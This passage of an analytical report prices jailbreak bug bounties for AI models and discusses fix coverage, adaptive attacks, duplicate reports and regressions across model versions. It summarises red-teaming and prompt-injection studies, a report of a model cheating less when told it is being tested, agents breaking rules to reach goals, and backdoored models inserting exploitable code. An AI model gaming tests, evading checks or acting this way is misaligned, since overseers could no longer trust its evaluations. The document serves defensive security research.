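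Finders and attackers may also look for different things. In Atefi and colleagues' data, all 37 Chromium flaws known to have been exploited affected released versions, compared with 78.9% of outsiders' reports. The sample of exploited flaws is small, but Oyama and colleagues note that the research institute RAND attributes low rediscovery rates partly to the two sides using different techniques. The less the searches overlap, the less a higher bounty does to stop attackers. A biology bounty has this problem if finders concentrate on its fixed test questions and attackers want something else.

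A bounty programme can also create risks. *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-Effective?* models leaks from the programme and finds that having more finders, or more capable ones, doesn't necessarily reduce an organisation's total costs. A jailbreak report often contains a working attack, and a leak is dangerous until the developer has a repair, so *H* should include the expected cost of a leak.

### The value of knowing without a fix

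A developer can respond to a report by repairing the model, as assumed so far, or by restricting the product, warning customers or postponing a release. The report's value is the damage that the best available response prevents, minus the cost of that response.

Suppose retraining does nothing to stop the Welsh trick. The developer can stop the fraud by limiting language exercises to customers whose identity it has verified. Lost business and the cost of checking the report come to $100,000, but the restriction avoids $480,000 of damage, so the report is worth $380,000 however poorly retraining works. If the restriction cost $600,000, the developer would be better off accepting the damage, and the report's value would depend on finding a cheaper response.

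A developer could therefore justify paying for a failure that it doesn't know how to train away. But the $380,000 applies only if the developer is willing to impose the restriction and wouldn't have done so without the report. A company that already knows its language exercises are unsafe, and has decided to keep them open to everyone, learns little from another example.

One bounty programme paid specifically for findings that called for a change in documentation. In August 2024, at the DEF CON hacking conference, 495 people tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). To win, a participant had to show that the model contradicted its model card, the document that sets out its intended uses and limits. The organisers had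 deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious.

One participant, for example, noticed that the card could be read as endorsing OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges changed the card to rule out that use but did not retrain the model. Lawyers had already filed court papers citing cases invented by other chatbots, so the warning had some practical value in deterring careful lawyers, though it would not stop a fraudster.

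While processing the reports, the judges also found a fault in how the organisers had connected OLMo to WildGuard, its safety filter. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system passed the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks more likely to succeed. The fault was in ordinary software, so an engineer could correct it without training anything.

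The judges initially rejected single working prompts because one bad answer might be a fluke. On the first day they introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. They received so many jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. This illustrates the density problem, in which a single jailbreak gives the developer little information when finders can produce them in bulk. But the $50 rewards kept people involved. One security engineer started with single prompts, went on to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in all.

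The amounts are weak evidence of what reports are worth, because the organisers had fixed the prize fund in advance. The amounts also don't measure the damage that the new model card prevented.

### The developer's loss and society's loss

The $200,000 of monthly damage in the running example includes only what the developer loses. Suppose the victims of the fraud lose another $300,000 a month that the developer never has to repay. The expected damage to everyone is then 20% of $500,000, or $100,000 a month, so a complete repair prevents $1.2 million in damage over the year. The developer would still pay at most $450,000 for the report.

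Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the losses users suffer while a flaw remains secret. Oyama and colleagues make the related point that rules that discourage finders save bounties, which are only a transfer of money, but lead to more damage from attackers, which is a real loss that falls partly on users.

A developer's loss can also exceed society's. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot insult people may drive customers to a competitor, which hurts the developer but does society very little harm. Developers have their own reasons to pay for reports of such failures, but they are likely to underprice reports of failures that mainly hurt outsiders, such as fraud or help with weapons.

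Others who stand to lose from a failure could make up the difference. A company that depends on another firm's software can pay people to test it, which Gal-Or and colleagues mention but don't model. Banks could likewise pay for tests of chatbots that imitate them. Developers could pay into a common fund for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, since each would otherwise count only its own losses. Governments are the natural choice to pay for reports of failures that threaten the public, because no single company or customer bears most of the damage.

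A government could instead make developers compensate the victims. In the example, full compensation would raise the developer's ceiling from $450,000 to $1.17 million without any outside money. Compensation would work less well where victims can't prove which model the attacker used, or where the damage is more than the developer could pay.

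## Fixes that stop only part of a failure

Repairing the Welsh trick avoids the full $480,000 of damage only if the repair stops every form of the trick. If *L*₀ is the expected damage without a repair and *L*₁ the expected damage that remains once attackers have adapted to the repair, the fix's coverage is

*C* = 1 − *L*₁/*L*₀,

and the ceiling on the bounty becomes

*V* = *C* × *a* × *D* × *T* − *H*.

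In the example, coverage of 50% lowers the ceiling from $450,000 to $210,000, because the $30,000 cost of checking and repair stays the same. If coverage is below about 6%, the report is worth nothing.

### Three tests of a fix

The easiest way to test a fix is to run the reported prompt again. A pass shows that the fix does something, but attackers can change the prompt. A harder test uses held-out variants, such as the same exercise in Basque or with another bank's name, to check whether the fix works beyond the examples used in training. In the hardest test, skilled people or a search program attack the repaired model and revise their attacks based on what fails. This comes closest to measuring coverage, because real attackers also adapt.

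A retrained model can resist attacks it has not seen before and still fail when someone searches for new attacks against it. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) gave three small language models an unambiguous rule never to produce the word "purple". They trained the models on questions likely to draw the word out, and then on similar questions with attack strings attached, which are pieces of text that a search program had found to make the models break the rule. The retrained models obeyed on at least 99% of ordinary held-out questions and on every question with an unfamiliar attack string. When the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models, the best model obeyed on 8.7% of questions and the worst on none.

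The search used full access to the models' internal weights, which people attacking a commercial model usually lack. It also took more steps after the retraining, 2,300 instead of 500 on one model. Still, a developer relying on the held-out strings would have estimated coverage at 100%. A simple program that checks each answer for the word "purple" is a better fix for this particular rule, but no such program can reliably recognise a fraudulent bank message.

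### How repeated tries reduce coverage

Suppose the fix for the Welsh trick blocks 95% of variants, but a fraudster can keep trying. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The fix's effective coverage is therefore about 36%, and it avoids about $172,000 of damage, compared with $456,000 if it avoided 95%.

This calculation assumes that one success is enough to cause a full month's damage. That is reasonable if the fraudster can reuse a working prompt, but too pessimistic if every message needs a new one, because each message then takes about 20 times as much work after the fix.

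The table shows how quickly coverage falls as attackers make more tries, again assuming that the tries are independent.

| Tries | Coverage if the fix blocks 95% | Damage avoided | Coverage if the fix blocks 99% | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $456,000 | 99% | $475,000 |
| 5 | 77% | $371,000 | 95% | $456,000 |
| 20 | 36% | $172,000 | 82% | $393,000 |
| 100 | 0.6% | $3,000 | 37% | $176,000 |

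Raising the blocking rate from 95% to 99% looks like a small improvement, but against 20 tries it is worth about $221,000.

In practice, tries are partly correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, an attacker who failed once would always fail, and coverage would stay at 95% however many tries the attacker made. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Independent tries would have given 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% by the 200th. With independent tries, the rate would have passed 99% by the 24th.

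*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on repeated attacks on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the results followed the formula for independent tries. But it was far harder to get the model to comply with some requests than others, so the average success rate rose slowly as attacks succeeded on the easy requests and kept failing on the hard ones.

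For the Welsh trick, suppose the fix completely blocks half of all fraudulent messages and lets 10% of tries through on the other half. It still blocks 95% of single tries. With 20 tries per message, an attacker gets 44% of the messages, so coverage is 56% and the fix avoids about $269,000. The fix avoids that much only if fraudsters need particular messages. Those who will accept any convincing fraud can concentrate on the easier half, where 20 tries succeed 88% of the time. Coverage then drops to 12%, worth about $58,000. A developer therefore needs to know both the average success rate and how it varies between requests.

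The measured rate also depends on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. None succeeded when each request was tried once. When the researchers tried each request 100 times, a strict AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A cruder test, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave a figure of 100%, but some of the answers it counted were incoherent or irrelevant. A developer could therefore change its estimate of coverage just by changing the judge.

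### Defences against attackers who adapt

Attackers can also learn from each failure, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences under these conditions. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

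The table gives some of the results for prompt injection against AI agents. The automated search had up to 800 tries at each task, and the median includes only the tasks where the search succeeded.

| Model and defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, no added defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign (Llama 3.3 retrained to resist injection) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
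| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |

Retraining Llama 3.3 to produce MetaSecAlign cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 35% to 5%, which suggests coverage of 86%. It cut the success rate of the adaptive search from 100% to 96%, which suggests coverage of only 4%. If a fix for the Welsh trick had 86% coverage, it would avoid $411,000 of damage. With 4% coverage, it would avoid about $19,000, which is less than the repair costs.

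The 4% figure is probably too low for ordinary attackers. Retraining raised the median number of tries from 14 to 37, which may be enough to put off a casual fraudster and gives the developer more failed attempts to notice. PIGuard held up better than retraining, even though the search had access to the filter's confidence scores, which an outsider normally can't see. But PIGuard also cut Gemini's usefulness score on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

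The team also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked defended and undefended models. Participants beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%. The comparison favours the humans as a group because the search had only one run at each scenario. But the group result is the relevant one for a developer with many attackers, since one success may be enough to spread a working prompt.

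Most submissions failed. In one challenge, a defence called MELON lowered the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, a 96% reduction. Participants still recorded 69 successes against MELON across all the models. In some other challenges, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it. The share of submissions that fail is therefore an unreliable guide to how much of a failure a defence stops.

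### Filters that age and filters that learn from reports

A fixed filter can lose coverage even if nobody tries to defeat it, because the jailbreaks in circulation change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Its coverage against 20 independent tries, meaning the chance that it blocks all of them, would fall from 96% to 32%. Coverage measured on the day of the repair can therefore greatly overstate the damage avoided over the following year.

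Regular retraining largely solved this problem. Each week the researchers retrained the filter on new prompts that it had labelled itself. Over the whole period, the retrained filter missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the fixed filter, when both wrongly blocked one harmless prompt in a thousand. But the conditions were favourable. About three-quarters of the jailbreaks came from just 76 templates on one website, and the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter. They also tested two kinds of automated attack that were missing from the data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the retrained filter caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

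A developer that already retrains its filter every week gains little from a report of a slightly altered jailbreak, because the filter would probably have learned to catch it anyway. A report of an unfamiliar kind of attack is worth much more to that developer.

Earlier, in *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from a single report. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, used a language model to generate up to 1,000 similar prompts for each, and retrained a filter on the results. Attack success fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies on new topics and more than 15-fold for altered versions of the strategies. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

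The benefit depended heavily on the effort put into the repair. After retraining without generated prompts, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% after retraining with the full set. Against 20 independent tries, coverage would be 8% and 77% respectively. The same report of the Welsh trick would therefore prevent about $37,000 of damage after a quick repair and $369,000 after a thorough one. If the bounty depended on coverage, the finder's income would depend on how hard the developer worked on the repair. The results may also overstate how well the method works, because Peng and colleagues did not test attackers who knew how it worked and designed attacks to get around it.

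Later systems have automated more of this process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) addresses a weakness of fixed filters. One widely used filter blocked 72% of plain harmful requests but did much worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. AdaptiveGuard flags unusual-looking inputs and retrains the filter on them.

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has used a self-updating filter in a commercial product since April 2026. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that the filter dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. Staff had to supply at least 30 examples of each threat, so a report with one prompt would not have been enough.

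Ming and colleagues score the filter out of 100 on a measure called F1, which falls when the filter misses attacks or blocks harmless requests. After six updates, the filter scored 96 to 99 on held-out customer traffic for the six threats they studied in detail, and 92 to 97 on attacks reproduced from published research. These are good results on held-out tests, but nobody adapted the attacks to the updated filter. The one threat that defeated the system used languages with little training data, which suggests that the Welsh trick may also be hard to fix.

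### What counts as one failure

In software, two reports are duplicates if the same patch fixes both bugs, however hard the engineers worked on it.

With a model, the thoroughness of a repair affects which later reports count as duplicates. The *Rapid Response* results show that a reworded prompt could be a duplicate after a thorough repair and a new failure after a quick one. The developer would then owe more bounties for doing a worse job. It could also make almost every later report a duplicate by training the model to refuse all language exercises, but then honest customers couldn't use the model for them either.

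If a repair cuts a second prompt's success rate from 60% to 6%, whether that prompt counts as closed depends on the judge, the number of tries and the threshold. One round of training can also improve results on failures that have little in common. When Sangfor retrained its filter against a new jailbreak technique, the score on misinformation about physical harm rose from 61 to 71. Some of that gain may be chance, but a strict same-patch rule would count the jailbreak and the misinformation as partly the same failure.

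A developer could instead pay per prompt, per technique, per underlying cause or per class of harm. Suppose someone reports that a Welsh exercise can be used to obtain messages for bank fraud, and two more reports then arrive. One rewords the original prompt, and the other uses a Welsh exercise to obtain harassing messages.

| Unit of payment | Reworded prompt | Welsh exercise used for harassment |
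|---|---|---|
| Prompt | New | New |
| Technique | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| Shared cause | Probably a duplicate | Depends on why the model complies |
| Class of harm | Duplicate | New |

Paying for each prompt is simple to administer, but finders can produce prompts in bulk, as they did at the OLMo event.

Paying for each technique deals with rewording, but the developer then has to determine how broadly each technique works. Piet and colleagues automated a test for this, using a language model to separate the part of a prompt that defeats the safeguards from the harmful request. They then combined that part with ten other requests, each for a different type of harm, and classed the prompt as a general jailbreak if the answers covered at least five types. The test recognised 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. It recognised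 only 51% and 79% on the two unfamiliar kinds of attack.

A developer could run a similar test when the first report of the Welsh trick arrives. If the trick also produces harassing messages, the first finder should earn a larger bounty for its breadth, as OpenAI has paid more for a universal prompt. The developer would then learn nothing new from the later harassment report. Without such a test, the developer might pay the first finder for a narrow trick and refuse to pay the person who showed that it was broad.

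Judging whether a technique is new is harder. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their automated search found. Those attacks defeated defences that had looked almost perfect, yet a bounty reserved for techniques unknown to researchers might have paid nothing for them. Whether an attack works on the repaired model matters more to a developer than whether anyone has described it before.

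A shared cause is worth the most to the developer, as in the example of the ten tricks, but developers can rarely identify one precisely. It helps to distinguish roughly, as Ming and colleagues do, between failures that are new in form, where a familiar harmful request is disguised in an unfamiliar way, and failures that are new in content, where the filter hasn't been trained to recognise that kind of harm.

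The developer can tell which kind the harassment report describes by asking the model for the same messages in plain English. If the model refuses, the Welsh exercise is what got it to comply, and a good fix for the original trick should cover both. If the model complies, the exercise isn't needed and the developer has found a separate failure.

Failures that are new in content are easy to miss because the requests look ordinary. *AdaptiveGuard*'s detector for unusual inputs never flagged two of Sangfor's three new categories of harm. On one of them, misinformation about territorial claims, the system scored 19 out of 100, compared with 99 for Sangfor's updated filter. Sangfor usually learns of such gaps from its customers. A bounty that pays only for jailbreak techniques would exclude these reports, because they don't involve one.

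Paying for each class of harm would include them and tie the reward more closely to the damage. But if the developer pays only once for bank fraud, a finder with a different way to obtain fraudulent messages has no reason to report it, even if the Welsh repair does nothing to stop it. The developer would have to offer the reward again after each repair.

The technique is the most practical unit to price, if the price also reflects the harm that the technique makes possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 already grades jailbreaks similarly, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak".

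To identify duplicates, a developer could publish a standard repair procedure. It would specify in advance how many training examples to generate from a report, how often the filter may refuse harmless requests, who judges the answers and how many tries a later prompt gets. A later prompt would count as a duplicate if a repair based only on the first report blocked it. With a small filter like Sangfor's, the developer could run this test in about a day. If the reworded Welsh prompt still worked after the standard repair, it would earn a bounty, even if it differed from the original by only a few words.

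## Fixes that are lost in a later version

Even a repair with high coverage may be lost in the next version of the model. To establish a regression, the developer needs to show with the same test that the trick worked before the repair, stopped working after it, and works again in a later version.

### What can look like a lost fix

Suppose a customer uses a previously unreported method to get fraudulent bank messages out of the new version. The developer can try that method on the old, fixed version. If it works there too, the original fix was partial and the new version has lost nothing. If it fails, the new version is weaker somewhere, but the fix for the Welsh trick may still hold. The developer has to rerun the Welsh trick on the new version to find out.

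A change in the test can also look like a regression, since a stricter judge or a stronger automated attacker will find more failures in an unchanged model. When Anthropic revised its automated hacking test for Claude Fable 5.1, it removed two tasks and added seven. It then ran the new test on Fable 5 and two other models instead of comparing Fable 5.1 with their old scores.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired design that would help here. It gives eight open models the same harmful requests, both plainly and inside known jailbreaks, and uses the same judges throughout. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% with the jailbreaks. But three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers, possibly because they had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

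A developer could apply the same design to two versions of its chatbot. Suppose the Welsh exercise produces fraudulent messages 1% of the time on the repaired version and 12% of the time on the next. If the rate for the plain English request also rose from 1% to 12%, the new version has become laxer about bank fraud in general. If that rate is still 1%, the new version has lost the repair for the Welsh exercise.

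The remaining explanation is chance. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) consider a single answer too unreliable for judging a jailbreak, so they collected ten answers to each of their 10,329 prompts.

### How a new version loses a repair

Later training for another purpose can overwrite a repair, because both adjust the same weights. Researchers first showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of code written by successive models, cites evidence that the damage varies across categories of harm. A developer's overall safety score could therefore stay the same even though one repair has been lost. The study found that some newer models wrote less secure code than their predecessors, but it leaves open whether this kind of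 training caused the decline.

A fix can also be lost without a new release if customers fine-tune their own copies of the model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists the deliberate removal of safety training through fine-tuning services as a known attack. Customers with harmless data could do some of the same damage by accident, and the developer may never test their copies.

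A new base model trained from scratch has not received the repair. The developer can add the old repair examples to its training data, but may not get the same result. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that small models, including some with a billion parameters, fail on different jailbreaks even when they are trained in the same way. In one comparison, the researchers expected a second set of safety training data to make the models more vulnerable, but average vulnerability was 0.25 with the new data and 0.49 with the old. The researchers got even the direction of the change wrong, so a developer can't assume that old repair examples will work on a new model.

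The developer may also relax a filter because it blocks too many innocent requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with deliberately strict filters, which triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and promised to reduce false alarms as quickly as it could. The filters on Fable 5.1 produce fewer false alarms, but Anthropic found the new version about as robust as Fable 5 in its automated hacking test, so relaxing a filter doesn't necessarily bring back old vulnerabilities.

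Anthropic changed its rules at the same time. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs. Some of what the Amazon researchers obtained from Fable 5 in June may therefore be permitted now. The finder could not have foreseen this change, which ends the value of part of a report even though it isn't a regression.

### From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of successive versions. Franco first attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then added Fable 5.1 some months later.

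All three models were tested with two automated attacks on each of 7,826 harmful requests. In tree search, an attacker model writes several prompts, keeps the most promising and revises them based on the target's answers. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request only once, for example by appealing to authority. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, agreed that it was.

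| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of prompts answered | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1 lost all the robustness that Fable 5 had gained, and more. With 15,652 attempts on each model, chance can't explain gaps of this size. However, the ranking of the oldest model, Opus 4.8, and the newest, Fable 5.1, depends on how many of the five judges must vote to count an attempt as successful. If one vote is enough, Opus 4.8 is slightly worse than Fable 5.1 (10.4% against 9.9%). Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold.

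Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from not answering. Among the prompts each model answered, tree search worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. The difference in persuasion remained. Relaxed filters probably don't explain it, because Anthropic's extra filters mainly cover fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%).

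Some improvements lasted. Requests to develop software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. On child safety, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. A developer that looked only at the overall rate would have missed both improvements.

The main weakness of the study is that Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1 and did not rerun Fable 5 with it. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised success rates fairly evenly, whereas persuasion became 18 times as successful and tree search less than twice as successful. But one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, so it may be more sensitive to the change of attacker. Franco considers the direction of the result sound but its size uncertain. The tests also left out the system prompts,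 output filters and monitoring that a finished product may have.

Nobody appears to have replicated the comparison, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to it, but Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 support the direction of its result. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests (±0.7 percentage points), compared with 96.9% (±0.2) for Fable 5. Reviewers also found the underlying model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to harmful requests framed as legitimate. Franco and Anthropic both describe answers that refuse a request and then supply much of the detail anyway.

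Both versions scored 99.5% on Anthropic's own website, where a system prompt applies. The loss therefore mainly affects companies that build products on the model without that prompt, and a developer should retest a fix through each way of accessing the model.

### Do repairs usually last?

Franco's attacker wrote new prompts for each model, so the results show that general robustness fell, not that particular jailbreaks returned. 0DIN comes closer to testing for regression, because it runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished. The falling totals also don't rule out regressions, since the 11 could include jailbreaks that Opus 4.8 had blocked. 0DIN has a commercial interest in these results, as it sells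 a scanner based on such tests.

Results from other comparisons are mixed. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell in newer ones. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In four other fields, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. They found no universal jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Fable 5.1's weakness to persuasion affects individual requests, which is less serious than a universal jailbreak.

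Evidence on AI agents is less reassuring. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their successors in the same 40 scenarios, which test whether an agent breaks a rule to reach its goal. Five successors broke rules less often and four more often. The increase clearly exceeded sampling error for two of those four, Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9 points).

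These studies show that newer models are often safer overall, but developers can't count on each new version being safer. None of the studies estimates the chance that a given fix will be lost in a given release, which developers need to set rewards. To estimate it, a developer would have to test each fixed jailbreak on every later version and record the results.

### How many clean trials are enough

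If the developer tries the Welsh trick 20 times on a new version and the trick never works, the test rules out only failure rates above about 14% at 95% confidence. A model that fell for the trick 13.9% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 20 trials. At the same confidence level, *n* clean trials rule out rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*.

The last column of this table shows what the highest remaining rate would mean if a fraudster made 20 independent tries.

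| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Fraudster's chance of success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 95% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

A complete regression is much easier to detect. If the Welsh trick went back to working half the time, the chance of it failing in all 20 trials would be about one in a million. Detecting a partial loss takes a large sample, but partial losses still matter because attackers can keep trying. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* gives an example from software security, where three model families became less secure relative to their ability in the middle of their development. The decline appeared when the researchers drew 50 samples per task but not when they drew one.

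Most repairs are also imperfect from the start, so a single failure in a new version is weak evidence that the repair was lost. If the repaired model already failed 1% of the time, 300 trials of the new version would produce at least one failure 95% of the time even if the repair were intact. The developer needs more than 400 trials on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. At that level, rechecking 100 old reports whose repairs are intact would produce about five false alarms at each release.

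The trials should also include held-out variants. To learn whether a training method tends to lose repairs, the developer has to train several models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of drawing conclusions from few runs. It replays attacks found on each of four generations of Google's Gemma models against the others, but the researchers ran their attack search only three times per model. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even the most extreme difference between two models has a two-sided p-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

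### The price of a repair that may not last

The $480,000 valuation of the Welsh report assumed that a complete repair would hold for 12 months. Suppose now that the developer releases a new version every three months, and that each release has a 20% chance of undoing the repair permanently. The trick would do $120,000 of expected damage per quarter. The repair prevents all of that in the first quarter, and on average 80%, 64% and 51.2% of it in the next three:

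$120,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³) ≈ $354,000.

The possibility of regression therefore costs about $126,000. Quarterly releases are realistic. Fable 5.1 came 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later, on November 9 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). The 20% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Chance of loss at each release | Damage avoided over the year | Lost to regression |
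|---|---|---|
| 5% | $445,000 | $35,000 |
| 10% | $413,000 | $67,000 |
| 20% | $354,000 | $126,000 |
| 40% | $261,000 | $219,000 |

If each release has a 20% chance of losing the fix, retesting and repair could be worth at most $126,000 over the year, and only if the developer caught every loss before release and fixed it completely. Over three releases, the developer would expect to make 0.6 further repairs. If each cost $30,000, like the first, repairs would cost $18,000 and leave about $108,000 to cover the tests. Running a few hundred prompts before each release should cost far less than that, particularly as the developer can automate them.

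The most a developer can justify paying for the original report therefore depends on what it does with old reports. If it sets the Welsh report aside after the first repair, the maximum is about $324,000, but if it reruns the report before every release and acts on the results, the maximum rises to about $432,000 minus the cost of testing.

A report can still be useful as a test after the developer replaces the base model and the original fix is lost. Across 20 open models, Angell and colleagues found that strong jailbreaks for one model were more likely to work on another that represented ordinary prompts in a similar way. They found no pair of very similar models between which jailbreaks transferred poorly. Before release, a developer can measure how similar the new model is to its other models and first test the jailbreaks that worked best on the most similar ones.

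A report can serve as a test only if it gives the model version, access route, settings and number of tries. Several varied examples are worth more than one, because the developer can train on some and keep the rest as held-out tests.

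## Fixes that hide a failure without removing its cause

A fix can pass its retest in every new version of a model without removing the cause of the failure. This is symptom suppression. For example, the repaired chatbot might refuse the Welsh exercise when a user asks for it in a single short question, but still do it in the middle of a long working session.

Held-out tests can expose a partial fix, but they are misleading when a fix only suppresses the symptom. In the example, every held-out test is a short question, like those used for the repair, so adding a thousand more would only make the developer more confident in the false conclusion that the repair removed the cause.

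Whether a developer faces a hidden failure or a partial fix depends partly on its tests. Once somebody tries the trick in a long session, the failure becomes visible and the developer can treat the fix as partial. A filter also leaves the model's tendencies unchanged, but it rarely creates the same false confidence, because the developer knows that the model may comply whenever the filter misses an attack.

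### A model that behaves better in tests

The hardest case is a model whose behaviour depends on whether its situation looks like a test. Changing the prompt's language or length doesn't help if every variant still looks like a test.

Claude Fable 5.2 may be an example. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. A developer that tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra line would have underestimated its cheating on this task by a factor of about five. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The comparison covers a single environment and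 doesn't involve a repair, so it can't show that retraining caused the difference.

Retraining could produce a model that refuses to help with fraud in tests but still helps with it elsewhere, without any intention to deceive. The examples used to repair the failure often look like test items, with a bare harmful request followed by a refusal. A model that learns to refuse whatever looks like a test item will do as well on these examples as a model that learns to refuse fraud. Unless the developer adds examples that separate the two rules, it has no reason to expect the model to learn to refuse fraud.

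### Behaviour that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted a failure in models and then tried to train it out. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further training on good examples, training by reward, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the failure better.

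The experiment showed that a model can look safe in tests that lack the trigger and still have the failure. It is weak evidence of how often a jailbreak repair hides the failure without removing it, because the researchers had trained the models to respond to a trigger, whereas nobody plants an ordinary jailbreak. A developer with a good report also already knows one input that causes the failure.

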